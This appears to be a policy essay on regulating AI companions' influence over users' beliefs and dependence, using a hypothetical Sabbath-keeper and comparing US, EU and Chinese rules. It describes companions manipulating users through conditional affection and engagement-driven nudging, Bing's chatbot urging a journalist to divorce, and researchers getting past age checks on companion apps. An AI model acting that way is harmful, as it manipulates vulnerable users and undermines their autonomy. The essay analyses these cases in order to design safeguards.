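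Several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Operators have a reason to be cautious because the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, take the profits and have a court order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

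Adults have to rely mainly on general consumer law. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Advice about the Sabbath might count as deception if it hid a commercial purpose, but a blunt opinion probably would not.

### Europe and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults and deals directly with manipulation. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is likely to.

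SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, examined how the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret these words. A technique can be "purposeful" because of the product's intended use, whatever its developer had in mind, which would help a user who could not prove what that was. But loneliness is not one of the protected vulnerabilities. Psychological harm counts, though the Commission's examples suggest that a companion crosses the threshold when it creates dependence that may lead people to hurt themselves or others.

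Miriam would therefore have to show that giving up the Sabbath had harmed her significantly. She could point to the friends she no longer sees on Friday nights. A regulator who also counted the loss of her religious practice as a harm would be deciding that she was better off religious.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent the harm done by months of conversations with a therapy chatbot that each seem insignificant. A companion could change someone's religion in the same way, and this would leave less evidence of harm than a decline in mental health.

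Other European laws protect Miriam in part. Data protection law treats religious belief as sensitive information, so a company generally needs her explicit consent to use it. That restricts what the provider does with her remarks about the Sabbath but not what the companion says in reply. The directive on unfair commercial practices protects her decisions as a customer, so it might help with a £2,000 lifetime plan. The law clinic and BEUC want the EU to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation in a Digital Fairness Act, which was still only planned when they reported in early 2026. Such bans could reduce dependence without regulating what companions say about religion.

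China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to control users' psychology or replace their social lives. It also banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, which might cover a companion that made its affection conditional on a user's beliefs. But the same draft banned content involving illegal religious activities, and the Chinese state decides which religious activities are legal, so believers may be better protected against pressure from a companion than against pressure from the state.

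The table shows how the American and European rules would probably apply to three ways of discouraging someone from keeping the Sabbath. The answers for children assume the user is under 18.

| | "I think you should stop keeping them" | "I'm not sure I can stay this open with someone who keeps doing it" | Months of gentle nudging, designed to increase use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No | No | No |
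| California, Adam's Law (children) | Perhaps, as discouraging a break | Perhaps, as encouraging emotional reliance | Perhaps, as discouraging breaks |
| New York, first law | No | No | No |
| New York, second law (children) | Yes, as a personal opinion | Yes, as an emotional appeal | Probably, depending on the wording |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Unlikely | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm |

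### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues argue that lists of specific dangers will always leave gaps. They would add an open-ended duty of care, requiring providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Their reason is that people who benefit from others' reliance should owe them more, which resembles one of the reasons behind the law of undue influence. They also suggest limiting the duty with ideas from equity, such as unconscionability.

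Providers would complain that they could not know in advance what such a duty required. Fraser and colleagues recount that similar pressure in the United Kingdom turned a proposed general duty for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them. Fraser and colleagues would prefer guidance that regulators and companies keep revising together, with no guarantee that following all of it is enough.

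If a provider discovered by accident that its companions were discouraging days of rest, a general duty would require it to investigate and correct this even if no rule mentioned religion. But a "best interests" standard raises the same problem here as in a duty of loyalty, because someone would have to decide whether the Sabbath is good for Miriam. Where beliefs are concerned, legislators could limit the duty to preventing deception, pressure, exploitation of dependence and concealment of the provider's interest.

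### What developers promise and what their systems do

Developers' own policies address reliance more directly than most of these laws. According to Fraser and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to respect users' relationships with other people and not to affirm ungrounded beliefs. It also prohibits them from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda. A model that followed these rules would be unlikely to send Miriam's message. The rule about ungrounded beliefs is presumably meant for delusions, but a model could misapply it to the belief that God commanded the Sabbath.

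Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage independent thinking. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard resembles the test of whether Miriam would endorse her decision after time away. The constitution also says a model giving emotional support should care whether the user has other support. Both companies' documents warn against flattery, and neither company asks its models to agree with everyone.

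A model can fall short of these intentions. Sharma and colleagues found overconfident judgements in Claude's conversations, but those conversations probably took place before the constitution appeared, so they don't test it. Fraser and colleagues point out that outsiders also have little means of checking how consistently OpenAI applies its policies. Nobody can enforce those policies.

The law clinic and BEUC tested three companion products against their age rules. For six weeks the researchers played three invented users, each using one product, in conversations of about half an hour. Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI refused to register a user who gave too young an age, but accepted the same email address when the researchers entered an older age. Later, when the users hinted that they were younger than they had claimed, both chatbots carried on as before. Replika blocked the email address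 of a user who gave too young an age and, when a user hinted at being younger than he had claimed, asked him to confirm that he was over 18.

These tests show that a company can publish a rule its product barely enforces, though with one invented user per product, they can't show how often each system fails. Marketing can also work against the purpose of a strict rule. Replika handled age best of the three, yet its maker advertises it as "the AI companion who cares", and the researchers thought its design encouraged dependence.

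Age is easy to test because everyone agrees on the right answer. A test for influence over belief would need simulated users, including religious people, atheists and vegetarians, who mentioned a deep commitment over several weeks. Researchers could count how often the companion recommended giving up the commitment without being asked, and how often it appealed to its relationship with the user to persuade them. If it challenged believers twice as often as atheists, the provider would have found a bias it might not have known about.

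### Safeguards modelled on undue influence

The easiest safeguard to justify would forbid a companion to use its relationship with the user as a reason when trying to persuade them. The companion could tell Miriam that her Saturdays sound lonely, but not that it feels far from her when she keeps the Sabbath. Krook mentions that Bing's chatbot declared its love for a New York Times journalist and encouraged him to divorce his wife, though that declaration had no bearing on whether his marriage was good.

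This rule allows honest criticism, and a provider can apply it to all users without finding out which are dependent. Romantic role-play would be a little less dramatic for some adults, though a provider could still allow jealous quarrels within the story. New York and California have begun to restrict emotional pressure on children. The same protection makes sense for adults, who can also fear losing a confidant.

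A ban on uninvited challenges has a more serious drawback. Under it, the companion would not recommend giving up or taking up a deep commitment unless the user asked for its opinion. Suppose a man who talks to nobody else believes that his illness is a punishment from God. His companion may be the only one who could tell him that it isn't, and he may never ask. The companion could still ask him how he came to think so, and it would not have to agree with him, but some people would keep beliefs that make them miserable.

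The ban could apply to everyone by default, with each user free to switch it off, so that the provider need not identify dependent users. A ban limited to dependent users would let companions speak more frankly to everyone else, but the provider would have to search private conversations for signs of dependence, such as lost sleep, cancelled dinners and fear of the companion's disapproval. That search would produce a list of its most dependent customers, which a dishonest provider could exploit. Most users would lose little under the default, because few want unsolicited advice on their religion from an app.

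Switching the protection off would require the user's consent, which is weak if the companion asks for it in the middle of an intimate conversation. European data protection law recognises a version of this problem, since it doesn't treat consent to the use of personal data as free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. The provider should therefore put the choice in the app's settings, where the companion can't press the user for a particular answer, and ask again every few months. The provider can record that Miriam wants to be asked before any discussion of religion without recording which religion she has. Many people will still click through the question without reading it, as they do with cookie notices.

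When a user does want to discuss a commitment, the companion could suggest people to talk to, both inside and outside her tradition. Miriam might speak to her rabbi, her sister and a friend who gave up the Sabbath years ago. Suggesting only the rabbi or only the friend would favour one choice over the other. Sometimes a person's own community is the danger, as it may be for a gay teenager whose church would tell his parents. The companion should ask whether it is safe for him to talk to someone before it names anyone. The laws for children forbid a chatbot to keep a child away from suitable adults but don't require it to suggest any.

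Disclosure would help Miriam if it covered the provider's interest in how she spends her Saturdays. She already knows that her companion is an AI system, so she learns nothing from a reminder every three hours, and Krook reports growing evidence that such labels can even increase people's trust. She should hear about the provider's interest when the companion gives its opinion, because she will not think of a sentence in the terms of service on a Thursday evening. As with a therapist's disclosure, though, this might also increase her trust.

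The provider could also offer a second opinion from a system that doesn't share her history with the companion. That system wouldn't have months of her complaints to echo or any affection to withdraw. But if it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistake, and the matching answers would look like independent agreement. It may also have too little information, like the solicitor in *Inche Noriah*. Miriam could write a short account of her situation herself, including the Friday dinners, and send it to a system from another company. The answer should still only supplement advice from people who know her.

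New York's limit on memory will give children something similar, since a chatbot that cannot use what a child confided last week has to treat each problem as new. The limit may do less to prevent attachment, because memory made little difference in the UK trials.

### When someone is in danger

A ban on uninvited challenges needs an exception for danger. If a diabetic user said that God had told her to stop taking insulin, a companion that replied only with open questions might let her die.

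The exception should depend on what is likely to happen, however strange the belief behind it. It would apply when a user seemed likely to do something that could soon kill or seriously injure her or someone else, or when another person was putting her in that position. The companion should state the danger plainly: "Without insulin you could die within days. Please take it and ring your doctor now." It does not have to argue about whether God speaks to her, and it should leave her faith alone once she is safe. It should give her an emergency number and might suggest she talk to her clergyman, since she may believe him when he says that her religion does not require this.

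Challenging a dangerous act can even be consistent with the user's religion. If Miriam said on a Friday night that she could not live through another Saturday, the companion should tell her to call for help immediately. Jewish law suspends Sabbath restrictions to save a life, so using the phone would not violate the Sabbath.

People sometimes make dangerous choices after careful thought. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may understand the risk. The companion could tell him once that he might die and urge him to talk to his surgeon, but it shouldn't argue against his religion every evening until the operation. The woman who thinks God wants her to stay with a violent husband is in continuing danger, so the companion can keep offering her a helpline and a plan for leaving safely. It can do this without trying to persuade her that marriage isn't sacred.

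Other beliefs do harm without endangering anyone's life. A father may refuse to speak to his daughter because she married outside their religion. The exception would not cover him, though the companion could decline to praise his decision and could answer honestly if he asked about it. If he never asks, some of the harm from the rule may fall on his daughter.

Detecting danger also requires the provider to monitor conversations, and looking for a rare danger produces many false alarms. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 0.15% for conversations that involve suicidal thoughts or intent, on a service with around 800 million users. Suppose that 0.15% of those users, or 1.2 million people, are at risk in a given week. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 200 of the other users would raise about 4 million false alarms.

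The first response should therefore do little damage if it is mistaken, such as a direct question and a phone number. Calling the police or a parent requires much stronger evidence, and preferably a person who has read the conversation. OpenAI also moves severely distressed users to a less emotive model. This could calm an overly intense conversation, but a user in crisis might feel that her only confidant had turned cold. Some OpenAI users, not necessarily in crisis, reported a sense of loss when the company made its models less emotional.

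A provider could also use the exception as a pretext to attack religions it dislikes. Outside reviewers should read a sample of the cases, with names removed, and compare how the companion treats similar risks. If the companion warns a healthy Muslim about fasting during Ramadan but congratulates a dieter for skipping the same meals, it is reacting to the religion rather than the danger.
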